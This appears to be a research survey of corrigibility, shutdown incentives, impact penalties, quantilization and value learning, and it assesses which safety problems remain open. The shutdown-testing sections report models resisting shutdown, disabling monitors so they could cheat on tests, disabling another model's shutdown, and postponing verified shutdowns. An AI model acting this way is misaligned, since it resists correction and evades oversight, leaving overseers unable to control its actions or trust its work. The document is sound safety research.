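Soares and colleagues study a small version of the problem. An agent acts, its programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. U_N is the agent's normal goal, which may be wrong, and U_S rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a utility function U that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
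2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to cause it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to normal operation and 2 to shutdown, and there is an even chance that somebody will press its shutdown button. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 6. If it can block the button by giving up 1 unit of utility, its expected utility is 9, so it blocks the button. If shutdown had a utility of 20 instead, the agent might do something alarming to get itself shut down.

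*Utility indifference* adds a correction f, which depends on the agent's first action a:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button,
U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does,
f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

Here f is 10 − 2 = 8, so shutdown is also worth 10. Leaving the button alone is now worth 10 however likely a press is, and blocking it is worth 9. The agent also has no reason to give up utility to get the button pressed. Since f does not depend on the second action, shutting down is still the agent's best choice once somebody has pressed the button.

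### What indifference fails to secure

The same correction removes any reason to keep shutdown working. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy construction machines. Making them stop on command would lower its utility by 0.1, but if they can't stop, a shutdown is worth −100. If the agent leaves the command out, the correction f rises to 110, which makes shutdown worth 10. If it includes the command, it gets 9.9 whether or not it is shut down, so it leaves the command out. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the loss and however bad the shutdown. For the same reason, the agent would not give up any utility to repair a broken button.

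The agent also chooses its first action as if nobody will ever press the button, which gives it an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button on tails. If nothing has pressed the button, the coin must have landed heads, so the formula gives this plan a value of 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates the third condition.

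In 2016, Taylor and colleagues therefore asked for an agent that has no incentive to cause or prevent a change of goal, wants to preserve its ability to change goals, and has reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the mechanism that changes them. Utility indifference in this form does not fully provide any of these three properties. Arbital's *Utility indifference* likewise requires that the agent want to preserve the switch even when it can modify itself.

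### Interrupted learners and the off-switch game

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Armstrong considered agents that learn from repeated interruptions. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises the danger that such an agent may learn to disable the red button that interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong wanted the agent to learn the policy it would have learned without interruptions. Some common algorithms already do this. Q-learning, for example, values a situation by the best action available there, even if an operator forces a different one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) makes the main objection, which is that this approach requires the agent's picture of the world to leave out the agent itself and the shutdown signal, because an agent that can represent the button can plan around it.

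The *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, gives an agent an incentive to leave its off switch alone. The agent tries to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what that utility is. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the person, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the agent waits for the person to decide, and the person always judges correctly, the person allows the plan when it is worth 10 and switches the agent off when it is worth −6, so waiting is worth 5 on average.

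This depends on the person's judgement and on the agent's beliefs. If the person judges correctly only 60% of the time, waiting is worth

½ × 0.6 × 10 + ½ × 0.4 × (−6) = 1.8,

so the agent does better to bypass the person. It also has nothing to learn from the person if it is already sure that the plan is good. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that becomes confident, wrongly, that people value only the sensation of pleasure. It might then gather resources in order to put as many people as possible on opiates, and it would treat their protests as mistakes. The off switch would stop working in exactly the kind of case that people need it for.

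### Agents with no preference about how long they run

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about why shutdown is hard to secure. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the six assumptions behind the first:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
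- It does not mind shifting probability between results it is indifferent between.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices.
- It cares about the results of interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. According to *The Law of Stop*, the theorems also show that patience and the ability to discriminate between options, which make an agent useful, can strengthen its incentive to interfere with the button.

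Thorstad objects to how people use the theorem. A dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but may still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent can learn of a catastrophe from a request to shut down, and may prefer to comply if it respects people. This is a good reply to the claim that shutdown will generally fail when it matters most, but it helps less with the 2014 problem, because Soares and Fallenstein wanted correction to work even if the programmers had failed to give the agent the right concern for people.

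Thornley's own solution is to make the agent's preferences incomplete, so that it prefers one run to another only when both are the same length. This differs from indifference. An agent that is indifferent between a short run with one coin and a long run with three would prefer the long run if it offered four, whereas Thornley's agent would still have no preference. If blocking a shutdown costs a coin, blocking leaves the agent worse off in both short runs and long ones, so it doesn't block.

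Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave like this in small grid worlds, as Thorstad recounts. The agents learned to choose between run lengths at random while collecting nearly as many coins as possible for each length. Thorstad objects that this can be very wasteful. In one example, pressing a button extends a two-move game by three moves and lets the agent reach more coins. An ordinary agent tends to press it, but the trained one presses it only about half the time, however many coins are available. The loss matters when running longer would be harmless. Hudson objects on safety grounds that the agent plans for each length as if that length were certain, so it gives even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as much weight as a certainty.

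Other proposals change the agent's final goal. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose agents that want only to be shut down, so that a dangerously capable one would reveal itself by trying to get shut down. Such an agent might frighten or manipulate people into doing so, though Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this risk. Also in 2024, Max Harms proposed making corrigibility the agent's only goal, since any other goal could conflict with it. A nearly corrigible agent might then help people find its remaining flaws. But this requires a definition of corrigibility good enough to aim at, and finding one was much of the problem posed in the 2014 agenda.

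### Ranked rewards

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five separate rewards. From heaviest to lightest, they are for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for disobedience. Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal agent waits for approval, leaves the switch working and tells the truth.

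The result is less surprising than it sounds, because the agent gets its largest reward for waiting. The hard part becomes accurately measuring truthfulness and the other things the agent is rewarded for. Nayebi also proves a theorem for many rounds, which allows for errors in the rewards and covers new agents that inherit the same five rewards. But its conditions are very restrictive. Let γ be the factor by which the agent discounts a reward for each round of delay, and B an upper limit on the reward in one round. Each of three safety margins must exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ). The smallest margin is always less than B/4, so γ has to be below 1/9, which means the agent must give very little weight to future rewards. Even then, with γ at 0.1, the theorem's upper limit on the chance of failure over ten rounds is more than a billion times the ratio of the agent's error to what is left of the margins.

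Nayebi's agents are also safe only while nobody tampers with them. If an attacker might have modified an agent, no program can always tell whether the agent will ever misbehave, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's agent really can refuse an update, and refusing costs nothing. For each action, its new reward is the value that the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused all updates, plus a small bonus δ for accepting them. Suppose an agent is heading for a target and can make a detour to disable the shutdown signal. With δ = 0.1 and some illustrative values:

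| Choice | Original value | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 6 | 10.1 |
| Disable the signal first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the signal first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent's best choice is now to go straight there and accept shutdown. Hudson proves that this works for nearly any goal that does not value its own survival, with no loss of performance until somebody requests an update. It also works in the coin-toss case, because an agent that refused shutdown would still get 0 on tails and so gains nothing from the arm.

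The proof requires that the agent care only about the reward for its present choice, which it receives before acting, and that every other way of blocking updates leave the agent at least slightly worse off. The agent still has no reason to protect the update channel, so it will break the channel if the best way to do its task has that side effect. Hudson acknowledges that this remains a danger. An extension for successors penalises actions that create incorrigible agents, but someone has to supply the list of those actions.

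Hudson also described the new goal to three language models in a prompt. The models had coding tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. When told only to pass the tests, the models disabled the monitor 73% of the time if they knew they could. With the new goal, they did so 1% of the time. The new goal did not reduce cheating, which they still attempted in 92% of cases.

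### Shutdown tests on language models

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they gave the instruction priority over "literally any other instruction", Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

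Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models resisted only because their instructions didn't make clear which one took priority. Clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models, even when the researchers told the models that newer ones would replace them. This is strong evidence against a general drive to survive. It is weaker evidence against the worry behind the agendas, which never depended on such a drive. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its maths problems is responding to an instrumental incentive, and adding an instruction that outranks the task does not remove that incentive.

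Later experiments removed the emphasis on completing a task. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a study in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had a good history with. One of the researchers, Dawn Song, told Fortune that the prompts did not stress the importance of the models' goals. Google DeepMind had found that without that emphasis, models almost never schemed to preserve themselves.

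*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test so far, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software work and gave seven models a tool for verifying the operator's signature, so that they could check who was asking. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on another (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% in conversations with real developers. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, where the researchers also ran trials without the tool and hid fake requests in files that the models read.

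| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

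Unclear authority evidently explains much of the disobedience, but not all of it. In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it, saying that its finished work was "unsubmitted". Models gave various reasons for disobeying, and often gave none, so their stated reasons are weak evidence of what caused the behaviour.

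Biyani and colleagues point out that a model which manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score on their tests. The tests also cover only goals given in the prompt, and a model might defend a goal acquired in training more stubbornly. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Apollo Research, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, without being prompted, how its behaviour in training will affect later models. The model appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that a model could protect bad goals in the same way.

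Developers mostly rely on training for compliance. Anthropic, which makes Fable 5, says it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight (Axios, *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, November 2026). Fable 5 obeyed almost every genuine request when it could check the signature, and it ignored nearly every fake one, as such training should produce. This training is valuable and far more practical than any of the theorems. But a low rate of resistance could mean that the model has no incentive to resist, or that a trained habit currently outweighs the incentive. Behavioural tests cannot distinguish these two cases, and the goal of MIRI's agendas was a design that removes the incentive.

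### Rulings

- *Corrigibility* is open, because the off-switch game fails when the agent's model of people is wrong, and the later designs secure acceptance of shutdown without any reasoning by the agent about its own flaws.
- *Utility Indifference* is partly solved, because Hudson proves that a goal can accept updates without a motive to cause or prevent them, but only for an agent that cares about nothing beyond its present choice and has no free way to block updates other than refusing.
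- *Averting Instrumental Incentives* is open, because no design makes an agent want to keep itself correctable in general, and the results on shutdown do not remove the incentive to gather resources.

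## Limiting an agent's side effects and effort

An agent that accepts shutdown can still do a lot of damage before anyone thinks of shutting it down. Another safeguard is to give the agent an incentive to have a low impact, so that a badly chosen goal does less harm. The 2014 list calls the problem of doing this safely *domesticity*. Soares and Fallenstein point out that "low impact" is hard even to specify. An agent can't avoid all physical effects, because its memory is physical. It also influences its programmers, who influence the rest of the world in chaotic ways.

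The 2016 list has two related problems. *Impact Measures* is about finding a penalty that discourages side effects but spares the effects people want. *Mild Optimization* is about getting a system to stop once it has achieved its goal pretty well, instead of using every available resource to do slightly better.

### A house that nobody may enter

Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein proposed measuring an agent's impact by comparing its plan with doing nothing. As Taylor and colleagues describe the method, someone picks a few key features of the world, and the agent predicts how likely their possible values are under its plan and under the "null" policy. The impact is the distance between the two predictions. One such distance is the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns one prediction into the other.

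Suppose the agent has to build a house, and one feature is the number of years the owner will live there. If the agent does nothing, the number is 0. If it builds the house and the owner lives there for ten years, the distance from that baseline is 10. If it builds the house but keeps the owner out, the distance is 0. The agent therefore has an incentive to finish the job and prevent anyone from benefiting.

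Taylor and colleagues suggest exempting anything caused by the finished house from the limit on side effects. This would allow the owner to move in, but it doesn't fully match people's intentions. It would also exempt the collapse of a badly designed house, and it wouldn't exempt spending money on materials, which is acceptable but isn't caused by the finished house. Taylor and colleagues would have the system ask its operator about such cases.

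### Keeping options open

*Relative reachability*, introduced by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues in 2018, penalises an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. The agent receives a small penalty for pushing a crate across a room, because it can push the crate back, and a larger one for wedging it in a corner. But the computation needed to estimate how reachable every state is from every other grows with the square of the number of states.

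Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most future reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a, with later rewards discounted. The designer chooses the weight λ. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 4 and 6 if the agent does nothing and 1 and 7 if it takes some action. The changes add up to 4 and the scale is 10. With λ = 0.67, the agent's reward falls by about 0.27.

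The auxiliary goals can be random. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers should have given it. The penalty also counts gains in ability. Otherwise an agent that expected to be switched off could hide from its operators without being penalized, since hiding only increases what it can achieve.

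Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds, each with one possible side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner or bumping into a person. By default they used 30 random auxiliary goals, but five were enough to prevent side effects. If the weight λ is above 1, the agent never finishes its task. Reaching the target ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve nothing, so the fraction in the formula equals 1 and the agent receives 1 − λ, which is negative.

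### What to compare with

Much of the difficulty lies in the choice of baseline.

| Baseline | Comparison | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the start | Penalises changes that would happen anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | Encourages *offsetting*: an agent rewarded for saving a vase from disposal may collect the reward and then dispose of the vase |
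| Stepwise inaction | Doing nothing at this step | Can underestimate delayed effects |

The house with the locked door is a case of offsetting. Relative reachability uses the inaction baseline and counts only losses, so by this analysis it can lead to both offsetting and resistance to shutdown. Attainable utility preservation uses the stepwise baseline, which caused a different failure. In one gridworld, the agent would be switched off unless it disabled its off switch within two steps. If the only auxiliary goal is to stay on and the discount factor is 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 and waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable it at the next step. The difference is only 1, but it would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with actual shutdown. The version that learned by trial and error failed this test. Planning several steps of inaction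 ahead gives a much larger penalty.

The formula also measures only the agent's own abilities. This gives the agent less reason to keep the owner out of the house, but it can miss harm to people that leaves the agent's options unchanged. An agent might exploit this by building a second machine that pursues the main goal by drastic means and keeps the agent's own abilities close to the baseline. The gridworlds do not test for such *subagents*, because their agents can only move around and push or remove things.

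*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved the work to SafeLife, a set of puzzles with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns. It was also supposed to leave green cells alone, but its reward did not depend on them. Its single auxiliary goal came from a network that had learned to compress each view of the world into one number.

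| Task | Side effects compared with an ordinary learner | Reward compared with an ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

A cruder method that penalized every changed cell prevented more damage in the last two tasks, but it usually earned no reward when new cells appeared at random. Attainable utility preservation is therefore most useful in a world that changes by itself, which is encouraging for real applications. Agents trained with it still caused damage while they were learning, and a large enough penalty weight made them stop moving.

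### Penalties for language-model agents

The idea has since reached language models. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the sum of absolute differences but replace the agent's abilities with scores from a panel of overseers. An action's penalty is the total amount by which its scores differ from those of a cautious default action. The weight λ adjusts itself after every step:

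λ_new = λ + η · (loss − α),

where α is the acceptable rate of violations and η sets the speed of adjustment. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.10, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and each clean step lowers it by 0.01, so the weight holds steady at one violation in ten steps.

They tested this on text adventures with ethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 judged matters such as harm and honesty. These are the results for one game:

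| Target rate of violations | Actual rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest option | 0% | 35.0 |

In a software test, weaker reviewers also kept a stronger agent's violations close to the target.

Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate cannot exceed the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof assumes that the default action is safe and that somebody observes each loss. The guarantee is weaker early on. If a weight of 1 were enough to make the agent always choose the default, a target of 10% would guarantee only that the rate over the first 100 steps is at most 21%. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that limiting the long-run rate is a poor safeguard against very rare catastrophes, which were the main concern of the 2014 agenda. The method also depends on overseers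 who recognise the harm, whereas Turner and colleagues had hoped to avoid listing harms.

According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), other work on language-model agents has mostly measured side effects rather than penalised them. One study it cites found that leading agents repeated an action in 56–74% of cases when the outcome of the first attempt was still pending or the request had arrived twice. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) tests whether agents know when merely reading something will remove an option they need. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) is closer to Taylor and colleagues' causal suggestion. Its method has an agent analyse a diagram of causes and effects before acting. This made agents safer on several kinds of task, but the method does not measure impact.

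### Choosing from the best one percent

An agent penalized for impact may still try too hard, for example by using every resource it has to keep bystanders from noticing it. Nick Bostrom suggested *satisficing*, which means accepting any plan that is good enough. But a clever system told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips with 99.9% confidence may first consider making as many as physically possible, and it would accept that plan because it meets the target.

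Taylor's alternative is the *quantilizer*. It starts from a trusted distribution D over actions, such as the actions a person might take, and ranks the actions by expected utility. A q-quantilizer then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative probabilities from D. For example, a 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1%.

Suppose each action a also has a hidden cost c(a) ≥ 0 that the utility function leaves out. The quantilizer's expected cost has a simple upper limit:

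1. Actions outside the top fraction have probability 0. Those inside have probability D(a)/q, because the quantilizer divides by q to make the probabilities add up to 1. An action on the borderline gets at most that much.
2. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
3. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up gives Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)c(a).

For example, suppose there are 10,000 equally likely plans, of which one causes 10 units of harm and the rest cause none. A random plan has an expected harm of 0.001. The top 1% by utility contains 100 plans. If the harmful plan is among them, the quantilizer picks it with probability 1/100, so its expected harm is 0.1, which is 100 times as much. If the harmful plan has the highest utility, a maximiser is certain to pick it and cause 10 units of harm.

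No strategy with the same guarantee gets more expected utility than quantilization. If a strategy picks some action more than 1/q times as often as D does, it will break the cost limit when all the hidden cost lies in that action. Each action's probability must therefore be at most 1/q times its probability under D. Quantilization maximizes expected utility within that cap by giving the best actions as much probability as the cap allows.

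### Where the trusted distribution comes from

The guarantee depends on how good D is, and Taylor and colleagues consider this the main problem, because a random draw from D must be safe and a random draw from its top 1% must probably solve the task. For hard tasks these requirements conflict. If only one in a million human plans would cure a disease, at most one in 10,000 of the top 1% would do so. To select only cures, q must be a millionth, and the limit on expected harm is then a million times the expected harm of a random draw from D. *Embedded Agency* describes q as a knob that improves performance while raising the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

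Repeated choices make the limit much weaker. An agent that picks from the top 10% at each step can make a particular series of three choices 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as often as it would occur under D. Subagents are also a problem, since *Embedded Agency* notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to build other quantilizers. MIRI had already argued that a quantilizer will avoid handing over to a maximiser if D gives that action very low probability, but this protection again depends on D.

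Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee also depends on what the utility function leaves out. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the omitted effects can be very bad but only moderately good. If they can be unlimitedly good or bad, only straightforward imitation of D has any guarantee. *when to use quantilization* argues that a fully general, autonomous task falls into this second case, because human actions have complex effects far into the future.

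Carey also trained quantilizers on recordings of people playing three games. Taylor and colleagues had suggested testing mild optimisers in games with exploitable glitches, and in Carey's pinball game a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers beat ordinary reward maximisers in all three games, but only one quantilizer, in a game about a hopping robot, clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two games, they did somewhat worse than imitation. So the experiments are better evidence for staying close to human behaviour than for selecting the best of it.

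### Best-of-n sampling and drift penalties

Developers of language models already use a close relative of quantilization. In *best-of-n sampling*, a model writes n answers and a reward model, trained to predict people's preferences, picks the highest-scoring one. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives that u, the fraction of the model's possible answers that score lower than the winner, has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. This density never exceeds n, so the expected hidden harm is at most n times that of an ordinary answer. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit as a 0.01-quantilizer, and it picks from the top 1% of answers about 63% of the time.

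The limit does not guarantee better answers. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) notes that when the reward model is imperfect, raising n can select answers that score well but are worse. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a setting that moves smoothly between the original model and the highest reward, which gives finer control than changing n.

When developers train a model on such rewards, they usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the base model:

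E[reward] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) · log(π(x)/π₀(x)).

Here π is the trained model and π₀ is the base model. A q-quantilizer has a KL divergence of log(1/q) from its trusted distribution, or about 4.6 for the top 1%. But a low divergence does not guarantee the quantilizer's limit on expected cost, because KL is an average. Suppose the base model takes a disastrous action one time in a billion, and the trained model takes it one time in a thousand but otherwise behaves the same. The expected cost of that action is a million times higher, yet the divergence is only about 0.013.

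In 2023 Leo Gao and colleagues measured how the true reward changes as a model diverges from its base model. According to the summary of their law in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the true reward at first grows like the square root of the divergence, so four times the divergence brings twice the gain, but beyond some point it falls. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares the usual penalty with a method that does not refer to the base model. With the penalty, well-tuned models stayed close to the base model, but the other method severely over-optimised a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

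Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the penalty's success depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. Suppose a trained model gets a reward above t with probability c/t and otherwise behaves like the base model. This adds about c to its average reward, at a divergence of roughly

(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(reward > t) ),

where P is the probability under the base model. If the rewards are *light-tailed*, P shrinks at least exponentially, so the logarithm grows at least as fast as t and the divergence does not vanish. If they are *heavy-tailed*, P shrinks more slowly, and the divergence can be made as small as one likes by choosing a large enough t. The model can then earn an arbitrarily high reward, with almost no penalty, while being no more useful than the base model. Choosing at random among answers above a very high threshold, much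 as a strict quantilizer does, fails similarly under slightly stronger assumptions.

If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets quality rise without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found them consistent with light tails. They also searched for inputs with extreme rewards. Using the highest-reward input they found 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring for those two models, but independence probably does not hold in practice, and future sources of reward may have heavier tails. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why such training has worked so far.

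### Rulings

- *Domesticity* is open, because attainable utility preservation reduces side effects in small worlds, but it can miss harm that leaves the agent's own abilities unchanged, and nobody has shown that it would restrain an agent able to build others.
- *Impact Measures* is open, because no known penalty reliably separates a task's intended effects from its side effects without overseers who can recognise the harm.
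- *Mild Optimization* is partly solved, because a quantilizer provably limits expected hidden cost to a fixed multiple of the trusted distribution's, but nobody knows how to find a distribution that is safe enough and still contains good solutions to hard tasks.

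## Learning what people value

A quantilizer limits the harm a badly chosen goal can do, but somebody still has to choose the goal. Soares and Fallenstein thought that people could not plausibly write out their full intentions in machine-readable form, even for a simple task. They imagined a system that was built to cure cancer and did so by stealing resources, wrecking the biosphere with robotic laboratories and kidnapping test subjects. Its makers wanted a cure "without doing anything bad", but what counts as bad depends on culture and shared human knowledge. A system would therefore have to learn its operators' preferences.

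Learning what people value is not enough, because a system could work out exactly what its makers intended and have no motive to do it. Similarly, people know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms finds such comparisons with evolution informative but limited, most basically because evolution was not trying to do anything. But the distinction between knowing a goal and pursuing it does not depend on the comparison.

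The problem *Operator Modeling* is to model an operator so that one can extract the operator's preferences from the model, and so that the model can become arbitrarily accurate and represent the operator as part of the larger world. The philosophical problem, *Normative Uncertainty*, is what one ought to do when unsure what one ought to do.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed in 2000, starts with behaviour and infers the reward. It needs a *behavioural model*, which is a rule for how somebody with a given reward would act. A common choice is *Boltzmann rationality*, under which people usually choose well but make random errors:

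P(a) ∝ e^(β · Q(a)).

Q(a) is the future reward the person can expect after action a, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose β is 1 and the person chooses tea 73% of the time and coffee 27%. The ratio is about 2.7, or e¹, so Q(tea) must be 1 higher than Q(coffee).

Soares and Fallenstein called this approach "a good start". Its weakness is that people's errors are often systematic rather than random. If somebody makes the same mistake every day, the formula treats the mistake as a preference.

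### One choice, opposite goals

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied what happens when the learner does not know how rational the person is. They use the term *planner* for whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including all the biases. The learner has to infer the planner and the reward together. They make this as easy as they can by assuming that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. Its model of the operator's behaviour is therefore as accurate as the 2014 agenda could require.

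Suppose Ann can have cake or salad, and takes the cake. At least three explanations fit:

| Ann's planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Ann takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | 1 | −1 | Cake |
| Picks the worst option | −1 | 1 | Cake |
| Picks cake whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Cake |

Suppose Ann chooses cake over salad. A robot meant to help her should bring cake if she picks the best option and salad if she picks the worst. Watching her for longer does not help, because reversing both the planner and the reward leaves her choices unchanged in every situation. If the robot brings cake and is wrong, Ann gets −1 when she could have had 1, a loss of 2. If it tosses a coin, her average loss is 1 under either explanation. Everitt and colleagues had proved in a closely related setting that no policy can guarantee a loss below half the maximum.

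Preferring simpler explanations does little to rule out the implausible one that Ann always picks what she likes least. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Adding two minus signs to the program for "picks the best" gives the program for "picks the worst" with the rewards reversed, so the two have nearly the same length in any reasonable programming language.

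Some of the simplest explanations of a person's behavior are useless. One assumes the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for everything else, which means they never make a mistake. A realistic explanation has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. So Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any explanation people would accept is more complicated than the useless ones. They support this with examples rather than a proof like the one they give for the result about minus signs.

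They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about rewards or rationality that it cannot get from observation. People must share some, because they often agree about who is being irrational. For example, a learner could assume that people who express regret have usually made a mistake. It can't derive this rule from behaviour alone, because expressing regret is also behaviour, but a programmer can supply it. The theorem rules out learning values from behaviour and simplicity alone, but not learning them with the help of such assumptions.

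### How wrong the model may be

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines whether a nearly correct behavioural model could be good enough, because no realistic model of people will be entirely free of error. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate had developed a general way to determine which errors the standard models tolerate. That analysis could not distinguish small errors in the inferred reward from large ones, so in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they measured the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

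They proved that under any continuous behavioural model, including Boltzmann rationality, rewards at almost opposite ends of this scale can produce almost identical behaviour. If β is 1 and the reward for tea is 0.01 higher than for coffee, a person chooses tea 50.25% of the time. If the reward for coffee is 0.01 higher, they choose tea 49.75% of the time. A slight error in the observed frequencies can therefore reverse the inferred preference. The mistake does little harm in this example because the person barely prefers one drink to the other.

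An error in the discount rate, which determines how much less a later reward counts, can be worse. Suppose the behavioural model discounts by a factor of 0.91 per step, and the person really uses 0.90. Now add two terms to the inferred reward, a bonus of 910 for entering a certain room and a charge of 1,000 one step later. In the model they cancel:

910 − 0.91 × 1,000 = 0.

The person's behaviour therefore gives the learner no evidence about these terms. But at the true rate, each visit is worth 910 − 900 = 10, and if the terms are large enough, the room would outweigh everything the person cares about. Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest mistake in the discount rate can lead to an error of about 0.5, which they consider very large. So can small mistakes about how actions change the world. A wrong value of β is harmless because it changes only the scale of the rewards.

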